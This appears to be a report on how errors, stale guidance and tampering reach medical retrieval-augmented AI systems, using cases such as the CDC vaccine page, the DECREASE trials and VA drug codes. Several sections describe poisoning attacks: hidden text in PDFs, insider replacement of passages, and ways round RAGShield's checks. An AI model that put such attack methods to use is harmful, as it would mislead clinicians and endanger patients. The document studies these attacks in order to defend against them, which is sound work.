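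The day after the change, medical societies and patient groups objected in AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), writing that more than 25 years of research had found no link between vaccines and autism. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2025) quoted the American Academy of Pediatrics, which counts more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026) reported that WHO repeated in December that there was no link. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Kennedy's own research effort had yet to produce evidence of one.

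The scientific disagreement is partly about how much evidence a negative claim needs. Epidemiologists can show that vaccinated children develop autism no more often than other children, within a margin of error that shrinks as studies grow, but they cannot prove that no vaccine has ever contributed to a case. HHS treats that remaining possibility as a reason to withdraw the old statement, while the medical societies consider the studies more than enough to support it.

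The CDC's case is strongest for the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Reviews from 2012 to 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between this vaccine and autism. The 2012 reviewers found only one study, which had no unvaccinated comparison group, and they discounted it. This gap in the research on one vaccine is not evidence of harm. On the same page, the CDC acknowledges that reviewers found strong evidence of no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

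Other parts are weaker. The CDC cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from aluminum in vaccines. The agency picks out a figure from the study's supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminum among children born from 2007 to 2018. A study that compares many subgroups can easily produce a few such results by chance.

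The evidence strongly supports the medical societies, but "knowledge poisoning" is still the wrong term for what happened, because the responsible authority changed its own page, under its own name, and gave reasons. A hospital has to decide whether to keep treating that authority as decisive on the subject.

The public can challenge such a page under the Data Quality Act. In one correction request, sent on November 23, 2025, a toxicologist lists 24 objections. One concerns the CDC's statement that about one in two surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a role. According to the request, this figure comes from a survey that only 77 parents answered, 42 of whom blamed vaccines.

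This route is too slow to protect a retrieval system. The CDC (2026) aims to reply within 60 days, but on May 15, 2026, it wrote to another person that a request from the same November day was still under review. The letter does not identify the page. In April 2026, the agency answered requests from autumn 2024 about other guidance. It had changed that guidance by then, and replied that the requests no longer applied.

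A RAG system may also split the page so that the reassuring heading, the key points that contradict it, and the footnote are in separate passages. The answer could then depend on which passage the retriever ranked first.

There is little public evidence on how AI systems have handled the page. Wichita Liberty's *Updated*, a blog post written with research assistance from Anthropic's Claude, concludes that the old text was accurate and that the new text contradicts decades of research. This is an anecdote about a person who set out to evaluate the page. An AI assistant for doctors that must answer only from government websites would be much less able to contradict the page. A proper test would ask several systems the same question using the old page, the new page, or the new page plus a medical society's statement, and compare the answers.

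### Controls on editing and updating

Publishers can apply some controls before releasing a text, and hospitals can apply others before accepting it. The table lists what each could catch.

| Control | Editor acting alone | Paid or pressured publisher | Disputed official change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Most harmful edits, if the second person compares the old and new text | Little, unless the second person is independent of the publisher | Nothing, if the authority's leaders want the change |
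| Least-privilege editing | Edits from accounts that have no reason to touch the page | Nothing | Little, since leaders can grant themselves access |
| Public change log | Edits that colleagues or readers notice afterward | Patterns that favor a sponsor, if outsiders study the log | Nothing in advance, but it shows what changed and who approved it |
| Alert when a dose or contraindication changes | "Weekly" changed to "daily" | A changed dose, but not a slanted choice of guidelines | A changed dose, but not a general statement about safety |
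| Delayed adoption of large changes | Edits that the publisher reverses during the delay | Little, since the publisher has no wish to reverse them | Nothing by itself, but it gives the hospital time to consult other bodies |
| Stated rule for conflicts between authorities | Little | Advice that other bodies openly reject | Most cases in which major bodies disagree |

Two-person approval depends on the approvers being independent. Several Practice Fusion employees could have followed the approval procedure and still passed a sponsored alert, because the company wanted the revenue. The Department of Justice therefore required an independent oversight organization to review and approve any sponsored alert before use. An outside approver costs more and takes longer, so a publisher might use one only for sponsored content and changes to information about high-risk drugs.

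Least privilege means that each account can change only what its owner's job requires. Suppose a publisher has 3,000 contributors, and each account has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of misuse by its owner or a thief. If every account can edit the methotrexate page, the chance that someone misuses at least one of them in a year is about 26%. If only five accounts can edit it, the chance that someone misuses one of those is about 0.05%.

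A useful change log gives the old and new wording, the date, the reason, and the person or office that approved the change. Without one, readers can easily get the history wrong. *Little Friends* (2026), a column on the local news site Positively Naperville, dated the CDC's "not evidence-based" wording to July 2026. That was eight months too late, perhaps because the footnote changed in July.

A log should record deletions too. The FDA removed a page that warned against false autism treatments, including chlorine dioxide, a bleaching agent. According to The New Republic's *RFK Jr.’s FDA Yanks Warnings Against Fake Treatments for Autism*, HHS called the removal a routine clean-up of outdated content. A corpus that mirrored the FDA's website would have lost the warning without receiving any new text to check.

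Alerts on clinical details work best if software compares specific facts. It can extract the drug, disease, route, dose, frequency and contraindications from both versions of a page and send any difference to a pharmacist. The software also needs to report a contraindication that has disappeared.

### Delaying changes, and the cost of a late warning

A hospital could wait two weeks before accepting any large change, so that the publisher has time to find and reverse a false one. If people take τ days on average to discover a false change, and are equally likely to discover it on any day, a delay of D days prevents about

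τ(1 − e^(−D/τ))

days of exposure to it. Every genuine change arrives D days late.

Suppose that one large change in 500 is false, that people take ten days on average to discover it, and that the hospital waits 14 days before adopting each change. The delay prevents about 7.5 days of exposure to the false change. It also holds back 499 genuine changes for 14 days each, a total of 6,986 days. The policy is worthwhile only if a day with the false text does more than 900 times as much harm as a day without an average genuine change.

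A rewritten introduction to a disease easily meets that condition, because delaying it harms nobody. But a blanket delay also holds back urgent safety warnings, when current information matters most. If a regulator announces that a drug has caused deaths among patients with kidney disease, some patients could die during the two weeks that the system withholds the news.

The hospital could instead accept added cautions at once and delay only changes that relax them, such as a higher dose or a deleted contraindication. The FDA's fast route for label changes follows similar logic. Under this rule, a switch to daily methotrexate would be delayed, and the kidney warning would go through. But a false warning can also hurt patients if it scares doctors out of prescribing a drug those patients need. The CDC's new text raises a doubt about safety, so it would have been accepted immediately. WHO's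 withdrawal of its opioid guidance would also have counted as an added caution, although the World Medical Association considers that change harmful.

A better system shows an urgent warning right away, next to the existing text, and marks it as new and unreviewed. A pharmacist then has a day to confirm it with the issuing body. Doctors will sometimes see conflicting statements, but they won't miss a genuine warning.

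The documented cases all lasted longer than any practical delay. Practice Fusion's opioid alerts ran for about three years, WHO's guidance stood for seven or eight, and the CDC's new wording was still online ten months after it appeared.

### Deciding between authorities

When two respected bodies disagree, the system needs a rule the hospital wrote in advance. Otherwise, staff may choose the body whose answer they prefer. The simplest rule ranks the authorities. If a hospital had ranked the CDC first on vaccines, its system's answer would have changed in November 2025, whereas ranking the American Academy of Pediatrics first would have kept the answer the same. A ranking is easy to program, but it leaves the system vulnerable to any bad change the top-ranked body makes.

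Another option is to keep using the last version that all the chosen bodies accepted until a clinical committee has reviewed the change. This would have kept the old vaccine answer in place. It could also keep bad advice in place when one body is the first to recognize a new danger, so the exception for urgent warnings must apply here too.

The system could also report the disagreement and leave the judgment to the doctor. That is honest, but presenting two positions side by side can make them look equally well supported, which they aren't in the vaccine dispute. The answer would have to state that large studies have found no link, that most medical bodies consider the question settled, and that the CDC now disputes this. A named committee should write that summary, because a language model working from a few retrieved passages may misjudge the balance.

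Whichever rule a hospital chooses should apply to individual subjects, not whole publishers. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* quotes several researchers who have lost confidence in the CDC, but one of them still considers most of its autism pages accurate. Removing the CDC entirely would also remove its advice on undisputed matters. History of Vaccines took a narrower approach with its article *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* (2025), adding a dated editorial note about the CDC's change and updating the text with other sources.

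The committee would have found WHO's pain guidance harder to judge. There was evidence of conflicts of interest among the experts, the benefit of opioids varied between patients, and the objecting organizations represented doctors who prescribed opioids. Because counting the organizations on each side would not have settled the question, the committee would have had to go through the two documents recommendation by recommendation, keep those that other evidence supported, and tell doctors which ones WHO no longer endorsed.

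## Errors and tampering between the original trial and the search index

After a hospital decides which authorities to trust, it still has to get their text into its index unchanged. Advice on methotrexate, for example, starts as a trial result and passes through several organizations and programs before it reaches a model. The table lists the usual stages, although some hospitals skip the data vendor and download files directly.

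| Stage | What can go wrong | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Researchers invent or lose data | Investigators who compare the results with patients' records |
| Guideline or label | A panel relies on a bad trial, or an editor miscopies a dose | Outside reviewers and rival guideline bodies |
| Publisher's file | Conversion to a web page or structured file drops text | Anyone who compares the file with the approved document |
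| Data vendor's feed | A code comes to stand for the wrong drug | Often nobody until a user sees an odd result |
| Hospital copy | An update fails, or a local edit breaks something | Staff who monitor what the system displays |
| Text extraction | Table structure, units or negations disappear, or hidden text gets in | Anyone who compares the extracted text with the page |
| Vector index | Passages go missing, or deleted ones stay | Staff who run test questions with known answers |

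### A guideline that relied on discredited trials

Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, were supposed to protect patients from heart attacks during surgery. Much of the evidence that they saved lives came from DECREASE, a series of Dutch trials led by Don Poldermans. He also co-wrote the 2009 European guideline, which recommended starting the drugs before high- and intermediate-risk operations.

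Poldermans's work came under scrutiny at the end of 2011. Investigators at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam examined five of the trials and found serious flaws in every one whose records had survived. They concluded that the data for DECREASE VI were fictitious. They could not find a record form for any of the 101 patients in DECREASE V, and the committee that had supposedly judged outcomes in DECREASE IV did not exist. DECREASE I, from 1999, was too old for their terms of reference, so its reliability remained unsettled.

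Darrel Francis and his colleagues at Imperial College London then pooled nine trials from outside the DECREASE series. Of 5,264 patients who started a beta-blocker before surgery, 162 died, compared with 129 of 5,265 who took a placebo. The pooled risk of death was 27% higher with beta-blockers (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%). In the two DECREASE trials with comparable data, the drugs had appeared to cut deaths by more than half.

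The cardiologists behind the guideline disputed this reading in the European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014). They objected that one large trial, POISE, largely determined the result, and that it gave very high doses immediately before surgery, which the guideline did not recommend. Francis's group argued that the POISE dose was close to ordinary practice, and that the case for starting the drug early and slowly rested mainly on DECREASE itself. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), a review in the journal *Circulation*, gives each side some support. Even without POISE, its pooled results differed between DECREASE and the other trials. Starting the drug within a day of surgery prevented nonfatal heart attacks but increased strokes and deaths. Without DECREASE, there were too few data to judge an earlier start.

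An estimate of the death toll caused a separate dispute. In January 2014, Francis and Graham Cole published an article in the *European Heart Journal* that put the possible toll at 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The journal removed it within 48 hours. According to Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014), the editor said that it contained scientific statements nobody had peer-reviewed, while Cole and Francis replied that they had only multiplied published numbers. They gave the calculation in a comment on the same page:

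40 million operations a year × 1.9% mortality × (0.27 / 1.27) ≈ 162,000 deaths a year

The fraction in brackets is the share of deaths among treated patients that the drug would have caused if it raised the risk by 27%. The total over five years is about 808,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it counts every patient who had an operation in Europe as having started a beta-blocker because of the guideline. Another commenter pointed out that if a fifth of operations are major and half of those patients are at high risk, the figure falls tenfold, to about 80,000. The estimate also varies widely across the confidence interval. The same formula gives about 38,000 deaths over five years with a 1% increase in risk, and 1.4 million with a 60% increase. Francis's group had earlier estimated up to 10,000 deaths a year in the UK, and Francis said on an NEJM blog that there was no reliable way to assess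 the extent of the damage. The evidence supports a real possibility of serious harm, but not any particular number of deaths.

A retrieval system that used the 2009 guideline would have given doctors a genuine recommendation, correctly copied from the right publisher. Checking the guideline's references against a list of retracted papers would have caught little, because as late as February 2014 only one of Poldermans's papers had been retracted, according to the European Society of Cardiology. By then the society and its American counterparts had jointly advised doctors not to start the drugs routinely, but a system that indexed only the guideline would have missed that advice. An operator therefore needs to record which trials support each important recommendation and watch for investigations as well as retractions.

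### Drug codes that changed on the way

Data that is correct at the source can also be wrong by the time it reaches another system. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally*, a 2024 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), describes such a failure. In October 2020, the VA began moving its hospitals to a new records system, which now belongs to Oracle Health. Five sites had switched by 2023, while 166 medical centers still used the old system.

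The VA gives every medicine an identifying number. When a doctor at a site on the new system prescribed a drug, the software sent the drug's number to a shared database. Hospitals on the old system used that number to check any later prescription for interactions, allergies and duplicates. A coding error changed some of the numbers when the VA's mail-order pharmacy processed several prescriptions together, so different drugs could have the same number. The error affected only the copies in the shared database, so patients received the correct medicines and the records at the original site were correct.

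If methotrexate had been one of the affected drugs, a doctor at a hospital using the old system could have prescribed trimethoprim, an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with methotrexate, without seeing a warning.

The error went unnoticed for more than two years. On March 31, 2023, a clinician at an old-system hospital received an alert about a drug interaction that did not exist, and staff traced the cause that day. Oracle Health corrected the software within a week, but the patch did not repair the numbers already in the database, so data from about 120,000 patients remained wrong. In November 2023, a VA pharmacy council withdrew its request for corrected data because the old prescriptions would expire by April 2024. About 67,000 of those patients had received prescriptions at old-system hospitals, and the VA did not know whether any of them had been harmed.

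Staff investigating the cause found further errors, including missing and duplicate records of prescriptions and allergies. The VA eventually classed about 250,000 patients as at risk. The original tests had covered the transmission of data to the shared database, but nobody had verified what the old-system hospitals received from it.

These were patients' prescription data, not reference text, but the case is still relevant to a medical RAG system because commercial drug databases also use codes to link a medicine to its doses and warnings. A test that only confirms that the vendor's file arrived would miss a code that now points to the wrong drug.

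### Decision rules that stopped without warning

Errors can also arise inside the hospital. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where software reminded doctors about tests and treatments. One rule suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

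Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients got no reminders, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so the failure had no visible effect at first. The number of reminders then slowly fell. One of the researchers discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the reminder and it did not appear. The team estimated that the system had missed 9,774 reminders.

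A second rule, for lead tests in two-year-olds, failed for 850 days. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently by mistake, and had left the permitted values blank, so no child could meet them. The hospital's manual change log contained no edit to the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. It estimated that doctors had missed 176,708 reminders, although several could be for the same child.

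People noticed much sooner when a failure produced too many alerts. After a server restarted, an outside service began reporting that no medicine belonged to the class that includes aspirin. The software then recommended that doctors prescribe these drugs to heart patients who already took them. Users complained almost immediately, but the hospital took several weeks to find and fix the cause.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 medical information officers at other organizations, and 27 reported at least one malfunction. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the proportion may not be typical. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar patterns across organizations, including trouble with code updates, software upgrades and moving content between systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication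 routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving codes for how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. That distinction matters for methotrexate too, because doctors prescribe it as both tablets and injections.

A missing passage in a RAG system would be hard to notice. If the methotrexate label failed to load after an update, the retriever would return the next-best passages and the model would probably still write a fluent answer. A hospital can look for such gaps by asking the live system a fixed set of questions every day and comparing its answers and citations with ones a pharmacist has approved. It can also compare the number of passages from each source before and after an update.

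### What text extraction can lose

A retriever works on plain text, which software has to extract from the publisher's files. The structured label files on DailyMed are relatively easy for it to read. PDFs are harder because many record only where each character appears on the page, so the software has to infer which words form a sentence or a table row.

Suppose a PDF has this dosing table for methotrexate:

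| Condition | Dose | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 7.5 mg | Once a week |
| Choriocarcinoma, a cancer of the placenta | 15 to 30 mg | Once a day for five days |

Software that reads the table one column at a time would produce the two conditions, then the two doses, then the two schedules. Every word would be correct, but the model would have to guess which schedule was for arthritis. If the software then split the table between two passages, "once a day for five days" might appear in a passage that doesn't name the disease.

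Units can change as well. Some older fonts draw the Greek letter µ where the file contains an ordinary "m". A dose shown on the page in micrograms (µg) can then appear in the extracted text in milligrams (mg), a thousand times as much. Superscripts often lose their position, which turns 10⁹ into 109.

A negation may appear only in a heading. A drug label, for example, may list pregnancy under "Contraindications", the conditions in which doctors must not use the drug. If the heading and the list fall into different passages, the passage containing the list might read like a list of conditions the drug treats. Repeating the section heading in every passage prevents this error.

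How often such mistakes occur depends on the documents and the software, so an operator has to measure it. A pharmacist could compare 200 randomly chosen dosing statements with the original pages. If all 200 matched, the true error rate would probably be below 1.5%, because finding no errors in n checks gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. A corpus with 50,000 dosing statements could still contain up to 750 errors, which is a reason to check every dose of the most dangerous drugs.

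Extraction can also add text that a reader can't see, because software may copy invisible words in a PDF or web page along with the visible ones. A pharmacist would see "weekly" in such a methotrexate document, while the model might also receive a hidden sentence with "daily". *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites PhantomText, an attack of this type that succeeded 74.4% of the time across five widely used RAG frameworks. An operator can look for hidden text by converting each page to an image, reading the words from the image, and comparing them with the extracted text.

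### Accidents, fraud and deliberate attacks

None of the documented failures was an attack on a clinical reference feed. DECREASE involved invented research data, and the VA and Boston failures were accidents. These cases show that false medical information can pass through trusted channels for years, but not how easily an attacker could insert it.

It is not known whether anyone has deliberately attacked such a feed. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe how a compromised vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once and escape detection for more than a year. They label their scenarios projections, "not documented incidents", and the vendor they describe supplies trained models, not drug information. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, since the VA took more than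 two years to notice an error that nobody was trying to hide.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Some errors on the way to the index are easy to detect with a hash, a short number that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number from a file of any length. Changing one letter of a methotrexate label produces a completely different number. If the hospital's copy has the same hash as the publisher's, the two files are almost certainly identical.

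The hospital has to get the correct hash from a source the attacker cannot change. If the file and its hash are on the same server, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. A digital signature avoids this problem, since the intruder lacks the publisher's secret key, but it does not detect an insider's edit.

An attestation is a signed statement about a document, such as who issued it, when, and what its hash was. Attestations are useful because legitimate processing changes a file, so it no longer matches the publisher's signature. For example, a data vendor that converts a drug label into its own format can sign a statement that it received a file with one hash and produced a file with another. The hospital can add its own record for text extraction. If "weekly" becomes "daily", staff can compare the files from each stage and find the first one with the error.

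These records prove who handled a file but not whether it was handled correctly. A vendor could sign a conversion without knowing that it had scrambled a dosing table. The hospital therefore needs to keep the publisher's original file so that it can repeat the conversion or check the converted doses against the original.

DailyMed's file checks appear to give limited protection against tampering. Its *SPL RESOURCES* page lists an MD5 hash beside each mapping file, which links labels to other information such as drug classes. DailyMed also lists MD5 hashes for its indexing files. Checking the hash will reveal a damaged download, but someone who prepares two files in advance can give both the same MD5 hash. The hashes are also not signatures, so they offer little protection if an intruder controls the download page.

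A DailyMed web service returns each label's version history. A hospital can use the history to check whether its copy is the latest, but not to prove who wrote the text. Patil writes that most government documents lack the infrastructure for signing, although the US Government Publishing Office signs the *Federal Register*, the government's daily record of rules and notices. It is unclear whether commercial publishers sign the guideline and drug feeds they send to hospitals. A hospital should assume that a feed is unsigned unless the supplier can show it how to verify a signature.

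### RAGShield and its test on Wikipedia text

RAGShield, which Patil described in an April 2026 preprint, combines attestations with checks on content. It was designed for government services such as tax advice and has five layers:

- The first layer checks each new document's hash, source, date and signature, and removes hidden text.
- The second ranks passages by similarity and trust, using the same formula as other trust-weighted systems.
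- The third compares new documents with those already in the collection and flags possible contradictions, unsupported claims and outliers.
- The fourth gives the model information about each passage's source and adds that information to the citations.
- The fifth keeps an audit record and decides whether to answer normally, answer with a warning, or refuse.

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, with 200 questions and 63 attack documents. The attackers ranged from outsiders without a signature to insiders who held a valid key and planted extra documents to support their false claims. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

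| Attacker | No defense | Signatures alone | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defense and adapts to it | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

Signatures stopped tampering by outsiders but not by insiders. A result of 0% on 200 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

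The experiment supports the full design less than the last column suggests. When Patil used the third layer's content checks alone, every attacker's success rate was also 0%, so signatures made no measurable difference to the complete system. Varying α, the weight given to trust, from 0 (no trust weighting) to 3 made no difference either. A simulated version of RobustRAG, the voting method, let through at most 0.5% of attacks. Several defenses may have done well because the attacks were weak, succeeding only 8% to 13% of the time without any defense, compared with 90% or more in *PoisonedRAG*.

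In a further test, an insider replaced 20 existing passages with copies in which a single number had changed, for example from 1788 to 1789. The attack succeeded 17.5% of the time, more than any attack on the undefended system, because RAGShield checks the content of newly added documents only. Of the attacks tested, this one is the most similar to changing one word in a methotrexate label.

Applying the same checks to revised documents would probably not have helped. The vectors of the original and altered passages had an average similarity of 0.9964. RAGShield flags a possible contradiction only when a new document's similarity to a trusted one is between 0.55 and 0.92, and treats anything closer as nearly identical. A methotrexate label that said "daily" instead of "weekly" would almost certainly score above 0.92. The outlier test would probably miss it too.

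Patil proposes storing the hash of every approved document and rechecking it regularly. That would expose any replacement, including one by an insider with a valid key.

The content checks also need a mostly clean collection to compare new documents with. When Patil poisoned 2% of the collection before switching the defense on, no attacks succeeded. With 5% of the collection poisoned, 5.7% of attacks succeeded, and with 10% poisoned, 12.9% did.

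Patil, the preprint's only author, reports no test on medical text. The prototype replaced digital signatures with a simpler method that uses the same secret key to create and check the code, so anyone able to verify a document could also forge one. When removing hidden text, it covered only invisible characters, not the hidden layers a PDF can contain. Patil also did not test a deployed language model end to end. The results are best read as an early check of the design, and the failure against in-place replacement is probably the most useful finding for a hospital.

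### Does risk fall with the share of signed documents?

Patil also claims a mathematical guarantee for the first layer. If p is the fraction of documents with valid attestations, and the attacker cannot forge a signature, the claim is that

attack success rate ≤ (1 − p) × success rate without the defense

Under this formula, having signatures for 99% of a collection would cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 0.9%. No experiment in the preprint tests this by varying p.

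The formula holds when every document has a signature and the system rejects anything without one, because an outsider then cannot add a document. It does not hold in general for partly signed collections. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 documents, of which 99,000 are signed, and still accepts unsigned ones. An attacker adds five unsigned passages about methotrexate. Signatures on documents about other subjects do not affect how these passages rank. If the attack succeeded 90% of the time before any documents were signed, it may still do so about 90% of the time, a hundred times the supposed limit. The preprint's introduction cites the *PoisonedRAG* result that five texts among millions were enough for an attack to succeed.

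The proof wrongly treats the unsigned share of the collection as the attacker's chance of success. That would be reasonable if the attacker could only alter existing unsigned documents, each question depended on one document, and the targeted questions were a random sample. But attackers choose their questions and need only one open entry point, so their success depends on whether the system accepts unsigned text on the chosen subject.

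Ranking signed documents higher could reduce the risk by an amount that depends on the trust values and the competing passages, not on p. A stricter rule is to require verified text for particular subjects. RAGShield's design requires a trust value of at least 0.8 for medical questions. A document whose only evidence of origin is a secure download from the right website can score at most 0.5. Storing its hash raises that limit to 0.6, and confirming the document against several official sources raises the limit to 0.8.

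Few signed labels are available, so a hospital that applied this rule would have to confirm each label against other official sources before using it. It could start with methotrexate and other drugs for which a one-word error can be fatal, and have the system decline questions about their doses until someone has checked the text.

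## Out-of-date guidelines and drug labels

Medical advice changes, so a text in the index can mislead a doctor even if it is exactly as its publisher issued it. Suppose a regulator adds a newly discovered drug interaction to the methotrexate label, but a hospital's index still holds last year's version. A doctor who asks about combining the two drugs gets an answer that cites a genuine label but omits the warning, and the patient is in the same danger as if an attacker had deleted it.

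An attacker can also exploit old text by blocking the hospital's downloads or restoring last year's file, which keeps a new warning from doctors without the attacker writing any medical text. P(write), the attacker's chance of getting a false passage into the index, must therefore include the chance of stopping or reversing an update. A data vendor's network staff may be able to do that even if they cannot edit a label.

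### Rollback and freeze attacks

Software companies face the same problem when they send out security fixes. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a scheme for secure software updates, defines two attacks that rely on old files. In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies files older than those the system has already seen. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying files the system already has, so it doesn't detect that newer ones exist.

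Signatures and hashes do not stop either attack, because last year's label still has the valid signature and correct hash it had on release. Before relying on a file, the system also has to check that

v_offered ≥ v_seen and t_now < t_expiry

where v_offered is the version number of the file on offer and v_seen is the highest version the hospital has received. The publisher regularly signs a short statement naming the latest version, and t_expiry is the date when that statement lapses. The version check blocks a rollback. The expiry check exposes a freeze, because an attacker without the publisher's key cannot sign a new statement when the old one runs out.

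Neither check delivers the missing update. The Update Framework aims only to ensure that a system can detect when someone is keeping it on old files. A hospital alerted in this way could phone the publisher or get the label from another official site. Few clinical publishers appear to offer signed, expiring statements, so most hospitals would have to rely on unsigned version lists such as DailyMed's.

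In a fast-forward attack, an attacker raises the version number so high that genuine updates look like rollbacks. Strict rollback protection can also prevent users from returning to the last good version if a new one contains errors, as MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, notes in guidance on device firmware. A publisher that released a faulty methotrexate page would have to reissue the earlier text under a higher number.

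### How quickly guidelines age

The harm from a freeze depends partly on how fast the frozen text goes out of date. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) assessed 17 guidelines from a US government agency that were still in circulation. The researchers surveyed 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and one was unclear. After 3.6 years, 90% of the guidelines were still valid, and after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6) about half were out of date.

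The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) concluded that the seven guidelines should be withdrawn. They covered common conditions, including depression, heart failure and unstable angina (AHRQ, 2002). *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*, a systematic review, lists other estimates of the time until an update, from three years for a British obesity guideline to six for US advice on prevention.

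A retriever fetches passages rather than whole guidelines, so the age of each recommendation matters more than the age of the guideline. Researchers in Spain followed 113 recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They repeated the original literature searches about four years later and sorted through 39,136 references. They counted a recommendation as out of date once a published study could justify changing it. The table applies their results to an index of 1,000 recommendations that nobody updates.

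| Years since the literature search | Still valid | Out of date, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 80 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 143 |
| 3 | 81.3% | 187 |
| 4 | 77.8% | 222 |

Most of these 222 recommendations would not give a doctor a dangerous answer. New studies reversed only one of the 113 recommendations, which was about drug treatment for depression. At that rate, about nine in 1,000 would reverse within four years, although one case is a weak basis for an estimate. The reviewers also agreed poorly on which studies were important enough to justify a change. The four guidelines came from one country's program and date from 2008 and 2009, so other collections may go out of date faster or slower.

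At a rate of 80 per 1,000 a year, freezing an index for a month would leave about seven more recommendations per 1,000 out of date, even if the publisher updated each one immediately. An attacker who froze the index at a random time would therefore do little harm at first, but could do a lot by waiting until a regulator was about to announce a fatal drug interaction and then blocking that update.

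The publisher's own copies of the Spanish guidelines were out of date, so faster downloads would not have helped. A hospital could not easily take over the publisher's job, either. Checking the four guidelines took 43 people a total of 1,171 hours, or almost 300 hours per guideline. At that rate, a hospital with 200 guidelines would need more than 30 people working full time for a year.

### A source that stopped

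Sometimes the publisher shuts a source down. AHRQ ran the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free public database that summarized guidelines from many organizations. Its staff set standards for admission and removed summaries of guidelines that were too old. On July 16, 2018, the agency took the database offline because its federal funding had ended. ECRI, the nonprofit contractor that had helped run it, later opened a successor.

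A hospital that had copied the summaries would have seen nothing wrong with its files, because they came from a government agency and their hashes would still match. If the update software treated a failed download as "no change", doctors would have kept receiving summaries from mid-2018, which are now more than eight years old. Half of AHRQ's own guidelines had gone out of date well before reaching that age.

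An accidental freeze like this can last longer than a deliberate one because no attacker has to maintain it. The organizations that issued the guidelines could still withdraw them one by one, but nobody would remove the summaries from the hospital's copy. An operator needs an alert for any source whose publisher has not confirmed its content within a set period, and a named person who decides whether to replace that source.

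### Generic labels that differ from the brand

An active regulator oversees drug labels, but a change to a brand's label does not automatically carry over to the generics. Each generic manufacturer has to update its own label to match. FDA's *Generic Drugs* tells companies to revise promptly after the brand label changes. Chan (2025), in *Best Practices for Generic Drug Labeling*, a set of FDA training slides, asks for revision "at the earliest time possible". Neither sets a deadline in days. Chan also directs companies to Drugs@FDA, not DailyMed, for the brand's last approved text.

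In practice, different manufacturers' labels for the same drug often differ. Indiana University School of Medicine (2012) described software, built by a researcher named Duke and his colleagues, that extracts side effects from label files with 94% accuracy. When the team ran it on 9,105 US labels, 68% of drugs with more than one manufacturer had labels that listed different side effects, and 77.9% of generic manufacturers had labels that differed from the brand's. Most differences were small, but a few drugs had very large ones, and the causes of these included missing tables, formatting problems and old reports of side effects.

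In early 2019, researchers compared British brand and generic labels for 31 long-established drugs. None of the drugs had fully matching labels, and 13 had critical differences. One generic label for promethazine, an antihistamine, omitted the rule against giving it to children aged two or under, because it may stop them breathing properly. The sample was small and deliberately limited to older drugs, so labels for newer drugs may match more closely.

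These discrepancies make it harder to catch a tampered label by comparing it with other manufacturers' labels. If two-thirds of drugs already have mismatched lists of side effects, a pharmacist would soon get too many alerts to review. The comparison has to focus on doses, schedules and contraindications, where mismatches should be rarer and more serious. An operator that indexes one label per drug should also choose the latest approved brand label where one exists, since picking a promethazine label at random might have returned the one without the age limit.

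In testimony for the consumer group Public Citizen, Zieve cited a 2012 industry figure that 45% of generics sold had no brand-name version on the market. Public Citizen explained that a generic company could change its label only by copying the brand-name label or on the FDA's instructions. If the brand-name drug had left the market, the generic's label could stay the same for years even as medical practice changed. Citeline's *US FDA's Label Updating Effort Needs Legislation To Impact Generics* reported that fixing this required a new law.

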